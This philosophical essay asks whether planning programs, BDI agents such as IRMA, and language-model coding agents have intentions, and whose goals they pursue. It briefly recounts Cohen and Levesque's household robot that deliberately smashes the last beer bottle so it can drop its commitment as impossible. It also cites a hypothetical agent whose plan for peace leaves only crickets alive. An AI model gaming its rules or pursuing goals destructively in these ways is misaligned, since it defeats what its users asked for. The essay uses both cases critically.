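According to the abstract, none of these explanations is adequate, because in them memory supplies only facts and past episodes, whereas resisting temptation requires remembering what one has decided to do. This objection seems right about the first explanation. The second is harder to dismiss, since acting early doesn't show that waiting looked better to people at the time. As for the third, a stored chunk that runs without being reconsidered would already be quite close to an intention.

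*Beyond Deliberation* proposes a compromise. It describes a woman who chose a career and never deliberately reconsidered it, but who finds months later that the plan no longer motivates her. Her memory of the plan has changed in that time. Disappointments have lowered its value to her, she has come to associate feelings with it, and the details have faded. Her intention to take one particular job may have become an intention to have a certain sort of career, which allows a similar job elsewhere that she would once have ruled out. On this view, she reconsiders the plan only when such changes are large enough to justify the effort. Human plans would then be less stable than Bratman's examples suggest, but unlike the engine's line, they would still rule out some options until they were reconsidered.

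### The two restaurants

Choosing between these accounts requires a situation in which a person with an intention would behave differently from an agent that looks only at future rewards. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues built one as a computer game in *Intention beyond desire* (2023). Fifty students steered a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The researchers told them to take as few steps as possible and warned them that each step had a 10% chance of making the figure drift to a neighbouring square. The instructions did not mention intentions.

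In the last of the ten rounds, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a player made a move that favoured one restaurant, the game pushed the figure one square in the opposite direction, which left that restaurant two steps further away than the other. Of the 50 players, 35 (70%) still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. Cheng and colleagues also ran a standard planning model that picks steps by their expected long-run reward, with some randomness added to imitate human slips. In 50 runs, it never went to the restaurant it had first headed for.

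Chance drifts in the earlier rounds occasionally had a similar effect. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases and the model in 26 of 52. When it left the first restaurant further away, people kept to their choice in 12 of 14 cases and the model in none of 10. People were also more likely to persevere the longer they had gone before showing where they were heading, which suggests that a decision grows firmer with time. However, two extra steps took a player only a second or so, and people might be less stubborn when more was at stake.

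A second experiment looked for what Cheng and colleagues call self-binding. Twenty players came to a crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach. Neither path meant extra walking. The model had no preference, but people's preference depended on how long they had been walking. They took the path to the single restaurant 86% of the time when they reached the crossroads after four steps, and 80% after six. An online repetition with 31 players found a smaller effect, 64% after four steps. The preference reversed when the game began at the crossroads, where only 34% took the path that closed off an option. Another 30 players showed no clear preference when the restaurants were moved slightly so that both paths kept both options open. So people seem to keep their options open until they have made up their minds and then prefer to close them.

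In the third experiment, twenty people played a game similar to Pac-Man. There were always two dots on the screen, and whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared. Someone who had already decided to go for the remaining dot next should favour it over the new one, and players did. They went for the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one, but went for the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps further away. When the distances were equal, they set off towards old dots after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for new dots. Cheng and colleagues call this a temporal leap, because the player has committed to a second destination before reaching the first.

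Children seem to acquire this habit at about the age of six. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. The six-year-olds chose the old dot 56.6% of the time, almost exactly the adult figure, and the five-year-olds 44.2%. The five-year-olds may not actually prefer new dots, since the margin of error for their figure includes 50%, but they clearly differed from the six-year-olds. Children who did better on a separate test of preparing their attention in advance also tended to stay with old dots more often.

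### Commitment in company

If intentions help other people rely on us, as Bratman thinks, the presence of others might strengthen our intentions. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the restaurant game in four settings, with 50 new players in each. The table shows how many players kept to their first choice after the deliberate push.

| Setting | Kept to the first restaurant |
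|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| On a shared screen with a program they believed to be a person | 88% |
| On a shared screen with a real person | 92% |
| Alone on the screen, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% |

The 56% is weaker than the original 70%, though still far from the planning model's result. The increase when someone else was present is large, even though the person with the book was not watching the screen. Nobody's success in any of the settings depended on what anyone else did, and sticking to the first restaurant made players less efficient.

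On the shared screens, people ended up at a different restaurant from the program in about 70% of rounds, although the instructions said that both players could freely visit the same one. People avoided the program's restaurant 71% of the time when it was first to show where it was going, but there was no clear sign of avoidance when they were first themselves, which happened in only 29 rounds. They behaved as if the program had claimed its restaurant, but it was an ordinary planner that broke ties at random, ignored the other player and had no settled destination. People evidently see commitment in a searching program even when there is none, so the impression that an engine is carrying out a plan is weak evidence that it is.

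### Adding a cost for switching

A sceptic about intentions can object that the planning model needs only a small change, such as a penalty of three steps' worth of reward whenever it changes destination. After the push, carrying on takes two extra steps, which is less than the penalty for switching, so the model would carry on, as most people did. When the restaurants are equally far away, any penalty would be enough to keep it on course.

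The repair changes the model more than it appears to. The original model chooses each step from the figure's present position alone. To penalize a change of destination, the repaired model has to record its previous destination and let that past choice influence later ones, which is more than Stockfish does with its principal variation.

Even so, this would not be commitment in Bratman's sense. The repaired model still compares both restaurants at every step and adds a penalty to one of them. This treats a past decision as one more reason, a view Bratman rejects. A committed agent mostly doesn't make the comparison. The two could behave identically in this game, but they should behave differently if the drift put the figure right next to the other restaurant. The repaired model would always switch, while someone who had stopped thinking about the other restaurant might walk past it.

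The other two experiments are harder to explain with a switching cost. Zhai and colleagues point out that in the dot game the new dot appears before the player has moved towards the old one, so there is no action to switch from. The cost would have to apply to a choice she had already made in her head, and the existence of such a choice is close to what the experiment set out to show. At the crossroads, a switching cost gives the player no reason to take the path to a single restaurant, because both paths lead to her choice equally quickly and the open one also lets her change her mind if that becomes worth the switching cost.

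Cheng and colleagues consider a broader explanation, that people stick to plans to avoid extra thinking. Planning for one restaurant is easier than planning for two, so this could account for the closed path. But it doesn't explain why people prefer the open path when the game starts at the crossroads, and telling the paths apart also takes some thought. Cheng and colleagues also mention an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children chose between good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Most stuck with their choice after it became the more costly one, although the task took hardly any thought.

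They suggest that people act as if someone were watching and trying to tell what they are up to, but admit that they did not design the 2023 experiments to test this. The later results on how people act in company fit the suggestion well, but they also leave room for the proximal account. If people find it rewarding to look consistent, a planner with that reward added might behave as they did, including at the crossroads. The experiments rule out a planner rewarded only for reaching a restaurant in few steps, but not one with additional rewards. However, each added reward makes the account less informative.

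A chess engine resembles the model in these experiments much more than it resembles the people. It incurs no penalty for switching, and its scoring doesn't reward predictability.

### Drinking the toxin

Some philosophers think rational commitment should go further than anything in the restaurant game. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire's million dollars depends only on intending at midnight to drink the toxin the next afternoon, not on drinking it. Suppose the illness it causes is as bad as losing 10,000 dollars.

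Backward induction deals with such problems by starting at the last choice. In the afternoon, drinking is worth −10,000 and not drinking is worth 0, whatever has happened to the money, so the agent will not drink. At midnight she can foresee this, so she cannot intend to drink, and she gets nothing. Minimax works the same way, since it assumes that the program will make the best move at each later turn. If the billionaire judged a program's intentions by reading its principal variation at midnight, he would find that it ends with the program not drinking.

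McClennen's resolute chooser instead compares whole plans at the start. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 990,000, and forming no intention is worth 0. She adopts the better plan and carries it out, even though by the afternoon she could do better by abandoning it. A programmer could build this by having the search choose a complete plan once and then blocking any further search. The search would find the plan, but the block would make the program carry it out.

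David Gauthier offers a test for when to keep a commitment. As Mintoff (2002) presents it in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, a person may rationally commit herself to an act that she expects to be worse than some alternative when the time comes, and may then consider only actions that fit the commitment. She may do this only if acting on the commitment leaves her life going better than if she had made none. The drinker passes because a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither. If the billionaire turned out to be a fraud and no money arrived, she would fail the test and could pour the toxin away.

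Bratman thinks it is irrational to drink the toxin in the afternoon, and that no one who understands the offer can rationally intend to drink it. A person can't rationally settle on an action if she already believes that, when the time comes, she rationally ought not to do it, and at midnight she believes this about drinking. He treats ordinary temptation differently because someone who puts off her task until Friday may well regret it afterwards, which can make it reasonable to stick to Monday, while nobody will regret leaving the toxin alone.

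Neither Bratman's planner nor a chess engine would win the million dollars in Kavka's toxin puzzle, so a program's failure to win it would not show that it lacked commitment in Bratman's sense. A better test is whether the program reconsiders a decision when it gets new information. A man who has decided to fly on Sunday may hear about a cheaper Monday flight and not reconsider, but a chess engine in his place would run the whole search again.

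## Programs built to keep intentions

If a program searches again whenever something changes, its old plan makes no difference to what it does next. Some engineers instead wrote programs that stored plans and kept using them. These programs come much closer than a chess engine to giving plans the roles that Bratman assigns to intentions.

### Shakey's executor

STRIPS made plans for the robot Shakey, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. PLANEX could not just run the actions in order, because a push might fail or somebody might move a box. For each action, it stored the facts that had to hold for that action and all the later ones to work. After every action, it compared these facts with its current description of the world, starting from the end of the plan, and ran the first action whose facts all held. For the earlier plan to bring three boxes together, the checks would be as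 follows:

| Check | Facts that must hold | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three boxes at b | Stops, because the goal holds |
| 2 | Robot and box 3 at d, boxes 1 and 2 at b | Pushes box 3 to b |
| 3 | Robot, box 1 and box 2 at b, box 3 at d | Goes from b to d |
| 4 | Robot and box 2 at c, box 1 at b, box 3 at d | Pushes box 2 to b |
| 5 | Robot at a, box 1 at b, box 2 at c, box 3 at d | Goes from a to c |

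If the push of box 2 fails and leaves the robot and the box at c, only check 4 succeeds, so PLANEX tries the push again. If somebody carries box 3 to b in the meantime, check 1 succeeds after the push and the robot stops without doing the remaining two actions. If somebody takes box 1 away, every check fails, and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

An executor that checks a plan from the end can improve it by skipping unneeded steps. STRIPS once planned for the robot to climb onto a box and straight off again before pushing it to a light switch. The conditions for pushing the box hold as soon as the robot is beside it, so such an executor would skip the climb.

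Unlike Stockfish's principal variation, this stored plan controls what happens next. It also has some inertia, because PLANEX checks whether the rest of the plan would still work, not whether a better plan has become available. If somebody opened a door that shortened the route, a fresh search might use it, but PLANEX would keep to the old route. However, a complete list of actions leaves no means to work out, and PLANEX does not use the plan to rule out other projects. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) also points out that the replanning programs of the time were designed on the assumption that the world would not change while they worked.

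### One cycle of IRMA

Bratman and his co-authors designed an architecture for agents that have to think while the world changes. Later researchers named it IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which means it stores intentions separately from beliefs and desires and uses the intentions to limit later deliberation.

Suppose an agent built this way has adopted three plans for the day: to read a certain book, to attend a meeting at one o'clock, and to collect a child from school. A cycle might go like this:

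1. A component called the means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the adopted plans. The agent has no way of getting the book yet, so the reasoner proposes borrowing it from the library or buying it at a bookshop.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the world, whether or not they serve an existing plan. Today there is a free concert at one, and the school has just called to say that the child is ill.
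3. The compatibility filter compares every option with the adopted plans. Going to the library, hearing the concert and collecting the child now would all clash with the meeting, so the filter drops them. The bookshop passes.
4. The filter override, which runs at the same time, checks whether any option meets a condition important enough to reopen a plan. The child's illness does, so the override readmits the option of going to the school now.
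5. Deliberation weighs the remaining options, using the agent's beliefs and desires. It compares going to the school with staying for the meeting, and the agent stores whichever it chooses as an intention.

The override makes the agent reconsider the meeting but doesn't determine what it decides, so the agent could still stay and send someone else to the school. The agent never deliberates about the concert, no matter how much it would have enjoyed going.

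The filter saves time only if it needs much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest simple tests, such as whether two activities overlap in time, and accept that a simple filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan or block one that doesn't. Leaving plans partial also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch rules out paying cash for the book but not buying it, since the agent can use a card. Earlier planners such as NOAH used partial plans only as steps toward complete ones, whereas an IRMA agent can start acting while parts of its plan are still undecided.

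A designer also has to decide how easily the override should reopen plans. In the lecture slides *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*, Payne (2017) counts it as a failure whenever an agent doesn't reconsider but would have changed its mind if it had. Bratman and colleagues are more careful, since ignoring a slightly better option may have been the right policy, as it was with the cheaper Monday flight.

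### Intentions or a working model

In IRMA, a stored plan creates new problems for the program to solve, rules out some options, is not easily reconsidered and leads to action. If these roles are enough to make a plan an intention, an IRMA agent has intentions. That depends on how the program uses the stored entries rather than on what they are called, since a programmer could rename "intentions" to "list 3" and the program would run exactly as before.

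When IRMA's filter drops the concert, the program really does avoid the work of evaluating it, even if the concert and the meeting exist only in a simulated town. A sceptic might say that IRMA only simulates an agent with intentions, just as a flight simulator takes nobody to New York. That comparison doesn't suit the filter, because its restriction on the program's thinking is real.

Bratman describes intentions partly by how they interact with beliefs and desires, and this supports a better objection. If IRMA's "desires" are only numbers that a programmer typed in, a critic can deny that the program wants or intends anything. This objection is about the rest of the agent, so adding more machinery for commitment would not answer it.

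Commitment can also go wrong even when a program follows its rules. Payne repeats a story from Cohen and Levesque about a household robot, Willie, whose owner asks for a beer. The first version agrees, then decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and the second version brings the beer even after the owner has said "Never mind". The third is supposed to keep a commitment until it is fulfilled or becomes impossible. It fetches the last bottle and smashes it on purpose, so that it can drop the commitment as impossible.

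The third Willie follows its rule about when to give up a goal when it breaks the bottle, but a person who intended to bring the beer would not break the bottle to get out of bringing it. In IRMA, the compatibility filter should exclude smashing the bottle because it conflicts with the plan to deliver it. This suggests that an agent needs more than a rule for dropping intentions, and that its intentions also have to shape which actions it considers.

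### From decision trees to intentions

IRMA doesn't specify how the agent deliberates. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013; first presented in 1991) shows how an ordinary decision calculation can produce intentions. In its example, Phil is a member of the US House of Representatives. He is sure to keep his seat if he stands again, which he values at 200. He could run for the Senate instead, which he values at 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. He can also commission an opinion poll first, and there is a 42% chance that a majority will favour the switch. He could retire, but he doesn't take that option seriously.

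A decision tree for this problem contains both Phil's choices and chance events. The conversion removes the chance events by making a separate copy of the tree for each way they could turn out. The poll and the Senate race each have two possible results, so there are four copies. Each copy has a probability, and its only branches are Phil's choices. Rao and Georgeff treat the copies as possible worlds and prune them in stages. Phil's beliefs contain every choice open to him, including retirement. His goals leave out retirement, and his intentions contain only the choices his deliberation selects.

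Phil's decision rule determines which options remain as intentions. If he compares worst outcomes, the House is worth 200 and the Senate 100, so he intends to stand for the House whatever a poll might show. If he maximises expected value, his intention can depend on the poll. Suppose he would have a 60% chance of winning the Senate race after a favourable poll and a 30% chance after an unfavourable one. Running for the Senate is then worth 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220 after a favourable poll and 160 after an unfavourable one. He therefore intends to commission the poll, then run for the Senate if it is favourable and stand for the House if it isn't. This plan is worth about 208, slightly more than standing for the House without a poll.

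Rao and Georgeff prove that the agent intends whatever sequence of actions its rule selects. But the result depends on defining intentions as the branches that survive deliberation, and a similar definition would make a chess engine's best line an intention. The choice becomes a commitment only when it limits the next decision. Rao and Georgeff note that if Phil already intended to run for the Senate, his next tree would contain no branches for the House. A program that pruned its next tree in this way would be using its earlier choice as an intention. The conversion by itself only provides a format for storing the choice, and Rao and Georgeff leave when to reconsider it to future work.

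### Plans without search, and search over plans

Many BDI programs never look ahead. Yao and Logan's *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* describes the usual cycle, in which the program takes up a goal, picks from its library a ready-made plan whose conditions hold, and carries out a step of one of its current plans. A program that controls a lift might have a plan for delivering a passenger: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger board, go to the destination, and let the passenger out. The first step is itself a goal, and the library has one plan for it if the lift is elsewhere and another if the lift is already there. The program doesn't have to work out what each plan would achieve, because the programmer did that in advance.

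Such a program keeps plans without searching over future states, so search is not necessary for holding a plan, at least if the lift program's stored plans count as held. Search is not enough either, because Stockfish searches over future states but keeps no plans.

If a program with several plans never looks ahead, carrying out one plan can make another impossible. Suppose a Mars rover has to analyse a rock and send an image to Earth. Analysing the rock overwrites the image in the rover's memory, and transmitting the image turns the rover away from the rock, so completing either job first rules out the other. To do both, the rover has to collect the rock sample and compress the image before it finishes either job.

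Yao and Logan use Monte Carlo tree search to find such orders. At each cycle, their program simulates many ways of interleaving the remaining steps of its plans. It ranks the orders first by how many goals they achieve, then by how evenly the completion times are spread. It then carries out one step. In their tests, the program ran 100 rounds of search per cycle, with ten random simulations in each round.

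They compared this method with others on 50 sets of ten artificial goals. In the easier static test, every goal had two possible plans of three actions each. In the harder one, plans had five actions, and each goal had a 75% chance of having only one plan. The last test used the easier plans, but roughly two facts about the world changed at random in every cycle. The table shows the average number of goals achieved out of ten.

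| How the program chose its next step | Static, easier | Static, harder | Changing world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish one intention before starting the next | 10 | 6.52 | 3.28 |
| Take one step of each intention in turn | 2.82 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Delay steps that would cause a known conflict | 9.72 | 8.30 | – |
| Favour the intention most at risk from changes | – | – | 8.56 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 10 | 10 | 9.08 |

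Taking turns between plans is the default in Jason, a well-known BDI programming language, and it did badly because one plan's steps kept undoing the preparations for another. Yao and Logan also simulated a lift in a ten-storey building with ten requests at once. Handling the requests one at a time delivered everyone, as did tree search, but tree search reduced the variance in completion time from 123 to 28.

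This program's intentions set the problem that the search solves, much as intending to fly home on Sunday raises the question of how to reach the airport. The search settles the order of steps and which plan to use for each goal, but giving up a goal for something more valuable isn't among its options. The program isn't committed to the order it finds, because it builds a new search tree on every cycle. Yao and Logan suggest keeping the best order until the world changes or a new goal arrives, mainly to save computation.

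### When commitment pays

How much a program gains by holding on to its plans depends on its surroundings. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing this with a version of IRMA. An agent moves around a grid that contains tiles, obstacles and holes. Each hole covers one or more squares, and the agent earns points by pushing a tile into every square of a hole. Filled holes disappear and new ones appear unpredictably. The task stands in for a robot's job of delivering messages around an office.

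The agent had two possible ways to deliberate. It could choose the hole with the most points, or allow for travel by calculating

likely value = score ÷ (distance to the hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

The doubling presumably reflects the need to walk to each tile and push it back. Suppose one hole is worth 12 points, is four steps away, and needs two tiles, one step and three steps from it. Its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. A second hole is worth nine points, is two steps away, and needs one tile two steps from it, so its likely value is 9 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1.5. The agent would choose the first hole if it went by points and the second if it went by likely value.

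Once the agent had chosen a hole, it ignored any other unless that hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin. With a large margin, few other holes passed this filter. With an unlimited negative margin, the agent deliberated about every new hole, so the filter had no effect.

In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their intentions at fixed intervals. As Cariani summarises the study, "cautious" agents reconsidered at every tick, "bold" agents reconsidered only after completing their current intention, and a third group came in between. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. Cariani thinks "stubborn" would be a better word than "bold", since changing one's plans can be bold too.

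The table shows why planning time matters. It gives the number of ticks an agent needs to reach a hole ten steps away if each step takes one tick and the agent stands still while it plans.

| Ticks per round of planning | Plans once | Plans every five steps | Plans at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 14 | 18 | 50 |

Suppose planning takes one tick. If holes last for hundreds of ticks, the bold agent reaches them in about half the time the cautious agent takes and usually misses nothing. If most holes vanish within eight ticks, the bold agent spends much of its time walking towards holes that no longer exist, while the cautious agent soon notices that a hole has vanished and can turn to a nearer one. If planning takes no time, the cautious agent can reconsider at every step without delay.

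So a program has little use for commitment if deliberation takes little time or computation. Pollack and Ringuette acknowledged that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. A chess engine's deliberation is not simple, since it may examine millions of positions per move, but it has time to do so and the board doesn't change while it thinks. Engines therefore lack one of the main pressures that make intentions useful to people. An engine can work properly without ever committing to a line, and an IRMA-style filter would probably make it play worse.

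Bratman's other reason for having intentions, coordination, still applies when deliberation takes little computation. The Tileworld experiments couldn't measure this benefit because their agent was alone. Cariani also doubts that deliberation will always take so little computation. Deciding when to change the subject of a conversation, or how to finish a half-written script, involves too many possibilities for a program to deliberate afresh at every moment.

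### Reconsidering on the cheap

An agent that can't deliberate constantly needs a quick way to tell when deliberation is worthwhile. Cariani finds the points margin in Tileworld too specific. If an agent needs only two more points to reach its target, it should consider a two-point hole nearby even when it is heading for a five-point hole far away. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would solve this, but deliberation consists mostly of working out that desirability.

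In another approach, the agent makes a separate decision about whether to deliberate. One such model, by Schut and colleagues, compares the distance to the intended hole with a figure based on the agent's average distance from the rest of the board and the number of new holes. Cariani objects that this ignores how many points the new holes are worth. He also doubts that such a rough test counts as reasoning about reasoning.

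His own proposal uses what he calls known determinants of desirability. These are features that affect how good an option is and that the agent can know at almost no cost, such as a hole's points or its distance. The agent reopens an intention if, for at least one such feature i,

d_i(alternative) − d_i(current) > τ_i

where d_i measures how good an option is with respect to that feature, and τ_i is the margin required for it. The alternative must also answer a question that the agent has already settled, such as which hole to fill next.

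Suppose the agent is heading for a four-point hole six steps away. It will reconsider for a gain of more than three points or a saving of more than four steps. Three new holes appear:

| New hole | Points | Steps away | Extra points | Steps saved | Reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | 4 | −14 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

If the agent deliberates by comparing points per step, it will reject A and switch to B. It never considers C, which is better than the current hole in both respects, because neither improvement is large enough. If it had considered C, it would have switched to it.

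Cariani accepts that such a test will make mistakes, since a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. A designer could catch C by adding points per step as another feature. But each combined feature takes more computation and brings the test closer to full deliberation. How much to include is a practical question, and Cariani calls for simulations to compare his test with its rivals.

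Unlike the restaurant planner with a switching penalty, Cariani's agent makes a few quick comparisons and usually doesn't evaluate the alternatives any further. This is fairly close to Bratman's view that people rely on habits to decide when to reconsider.

### Task lists written by language models

In IRMA, programmers specify how a stored plan limits later thinking. Language-model agents depend much more on learned behaviour. Each consists of a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, which it uses over many steps. A coding agent asked to add a login page to a website might first write a list: create the form, connect it to the database, run the tests. Software outside the model saves the list and includes it in the model's input at later steps.

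In the 2026 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that coding agents often write such a plan and then follow it. Under interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, they think it seems natural to call the agent's current plan its intention. They give no figures for how often agents keep to their plans.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, are more sceptical. They cite research from 2023 in which agents' actions did not reliably match their plans, though models have changed a great deal since then. Their main argument is that a language model keeps no record of its own from one call to the next, so a stored plan is "just another form of context", more text for the model to read. The model's output is partly random and can change with small differences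 in wording, so the agent may act differently if other software shortens or rewords the plan. Perrier and Bennett conclude that developers should measure how stable these agents are instead of assuming that they have lasting goals.

The instability is a serious problem, but keeping the plan outside the model doesn't by itself disqualify it. IRMA's deliberation component also reads its plans from a separate store, and a forgetful traveller may rely on her diary. The test is whether the reader treats the entries as settled. IRMA's filter does, because its code always excludes options that conflict with them. Nothing comparable forces a language model to follow its list, and it may rewrite the list at any step, so its commitment depends only on its learned tendency to continue with the plan.

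Goldstein and Levinstein mention further complications. Users set the agents' goals, and an agent typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour also reflects influences that may conflict, including its original training, later fine-tuning, and instructions from the developer and the user. In reply to the worry about instability, they suggest that each session might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the varied behaviour. The first reply could allow for an intention that lasts through an afternoon's programming, but not for one that the same agent takes up again next week. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the agents' dispositions are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires.

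The philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that the question has a clean yes or no answer. In the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he suggests that intentions may have a cluster of features, and that a language model's states could have only some of them. One feature is that an intention directs action instead of describing the world, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example and unlike the detective's. An entry on a task list can do both, since "run the tests" is an instruction until the agent ticks it off and then becomes a record that the tests were run.

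A researcher could test for some of these features separately, for example by changing an entry in an agent's list halfway through a job. Editing the line on Stockfish's screen doesn't affect its play, but a coding agent that reads "skip the tests" where it had written "run the tests" may well skip them. Skipping them would show that the list guides the agent's actions, but not that the agent is committed to it.

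A test for commitment would need to be more like the restaurant game. Halfway through the job, the researcher could offer the agent a slightly better method, then offer the same choice to a second agent with the same half-finished work but no list. If the first agent usually kept to its method and the second usually chose the new one, the list would have some inertia. The researcher would also have to check that the first agent had noticed the new method and would switch if the old one stopped working.

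## Whose goal a searching program pursues

Even a program that sticks to its plans usually pursues a goal that somebody else supplied. A user tells STRIPS to bring the boxes together, and Stockfish's programmers decided that checkmating the opponent counts as success. A planner's goal is one of its inputs, and a user can change it as easily as any other.

In the small game tree from earlier, the replies are worth 3 and 9 after A, and 5 and 6 after B. A program written to win picks B, because the opponent's best replies leave A worth 3 and B worth 5. A programmer could put a minus sign in front of the scores so that the program plays to lose, while the opponent plays as before.

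| | Program tries to win | Program tries to lose, opponent plays as before | Both sides try to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| Score for B | 5 | −5 | −6 |
| Move chosen | B | A | B |

The program now picks A. It examines the same positions with the same code, and no part of it compares the new goal with the old one or resists the change. In the right-hand column, the programmer also keeps the usual minimax assumption that the opponent wants the opposite result. The program then treats the opponent as trying to lose too, and it picks B again.

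Reversing the goal of a program with a trained network is a little harder. Reversing AlphaZero's values would leave its move probabilities unchanged, and these would still favour moves that used to win. In the earlier example, the search had tried A six times with an average of 0.6 and B four times with an average of 0.5, and the network gave A a probability of 0.8. Reversing the results changes the averages to 0.4 and 0.5, so B is now better. But AlphaZero's selection rule still scores A at about 0.91 and B at about 0.68. If the averages stayed the same, the program would try A seven more times before trying B. Retraining the network would remove this trace of the old goal, and the program would do nothing to prevent the retraining.

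When a route planner searches, the goal is clearly the user's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example of a tool in a 2012 critique of an AI research group, part of which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He describes the program as scoring possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displaying the best one. In his sense, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a user, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky also counts the chess engine Rybka as a tool, and he considers it a category error to say that such a program wants anything.

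When a driver uses a route planner, only the driver intends the trip. The planner would do the same work for a novelist who wanted to know how long her character's drive would take, even though nobody would intend to make that trip.

Some readers of the repost replied that a tool can easily be turned into an agent. One described a program that reports its best plan for peace on earth and carries it out when somebody presses Enter, leaving only crickets alive. Coding agents now routinely carry out the actions they choose. That ability makes a large practical difference, but it doesn't settle whose goal the program is pursuing. A self-driving car that follows its planner's route, for example, is still going where its passenger told it to go.

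### Who set the goal

One reason to deny that a program owns its goal is that people gave it that goal. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that artificial systems can set subgoals for themselves but that their overall goals come from the people who design and approve them. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn which answers are warning signs and decide, when the evidence is unclear, to advise the user to seek help. But the designers chose the aim of improving the user's health, and this aim explains why the software should be cautious.

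STRIPS likewise derived the subgoal of having the robot at location c, but the goal of bringing the boxes together came from the user. Popa calls some systems agents in a minimal sense because they follow goals, but she thinks only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own. She contrasts artificial systems with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction have a biological explanation. Even if researchers built artificial organisms that could reproduce, she thinks the organisms' behaviour would still serve the research project's aims.

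Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. If a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child, she doesn't want its designers to escape responsibility by saying that the robot taught itself to run. This seems right, but the designers can be responsible even if the robot has a goal of its own, just as parents can be responsible for what a small child does even when the child plainly wanted to do it.

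People didn't choose all their goals either. Evolution gave them hunger, and the traveller on her way to New York may love musicals because her parents played them at home. Dennett develops this reply with a thought experiment in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). Someone wants to see the 25th century, so she arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a freeway through it, so she puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

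The robot exists only to keep her alive, and its choices are good or bad by that standard. But she will be asleep and can't foresee what it will meet, so it has to work out much for itself. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, restates the moral using a phrase from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who calls people "survival machines" for their genes. If all the robot's goals are really hers because a design process shaped it to protect something else, then human goals are borrowed too.

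Dennett argues more broadly against the view that human thoughts have a meaning of their own while the states of machines have only the meaning that people give them. His example is a device that accepts US quarters in a drinks machine. It would also accept Panamanian quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. If the device is moved to Panama and its new owners choose it to detect those coins, a US quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett thinks the same rules of interpretation apply to people.

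A coach who wants to let a child win at chess can, without changing Stockfish's code, have it rank every legal move and then play the lowest-ranked one. The engine still searches for the best move, but the coach uses the results to lose.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because genes don't want anything. Somebody else's wish to reach 2401 helps explain why the robot stops to recharge, but no such wish helps explain why a person eats. Popa could therefore say that a program's goal, unlike a person's, already belongs to somebody else.

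But a goal can have more than one owner. Parents may bring up their daughter to take over the family bakery, and she may come to want this as much as they do. A taxi driver who accepts a passenger for the airport intends to go there, although the passenger chose the destination. Dung also thinks a theory of agency should be fairly neutral about origins, since otherwise it could not cover artificial systems or group agents. So the fact that people set an engine's goal doesn't show that the goal isn't also the engine's, but it gives no reason to think that it is. Anyone who claims that the engine has the goal too must say what it has done that is comparable to the daughter's making her parents' aim her own.

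### Learning what helps

Some philosophers try to settle whose goal a system pursues by looking at what it has learned. Fred Dretske thought that behaviour counts as action only if learning has caused an internal state to control it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when there is a red pellet in front of it. Eating the pellets is rewarding, so the bird learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets, and Dretske concludes that what the state represents helps explain the pecking.

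A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its designer made the connection. Dretske's requirement excludes the thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

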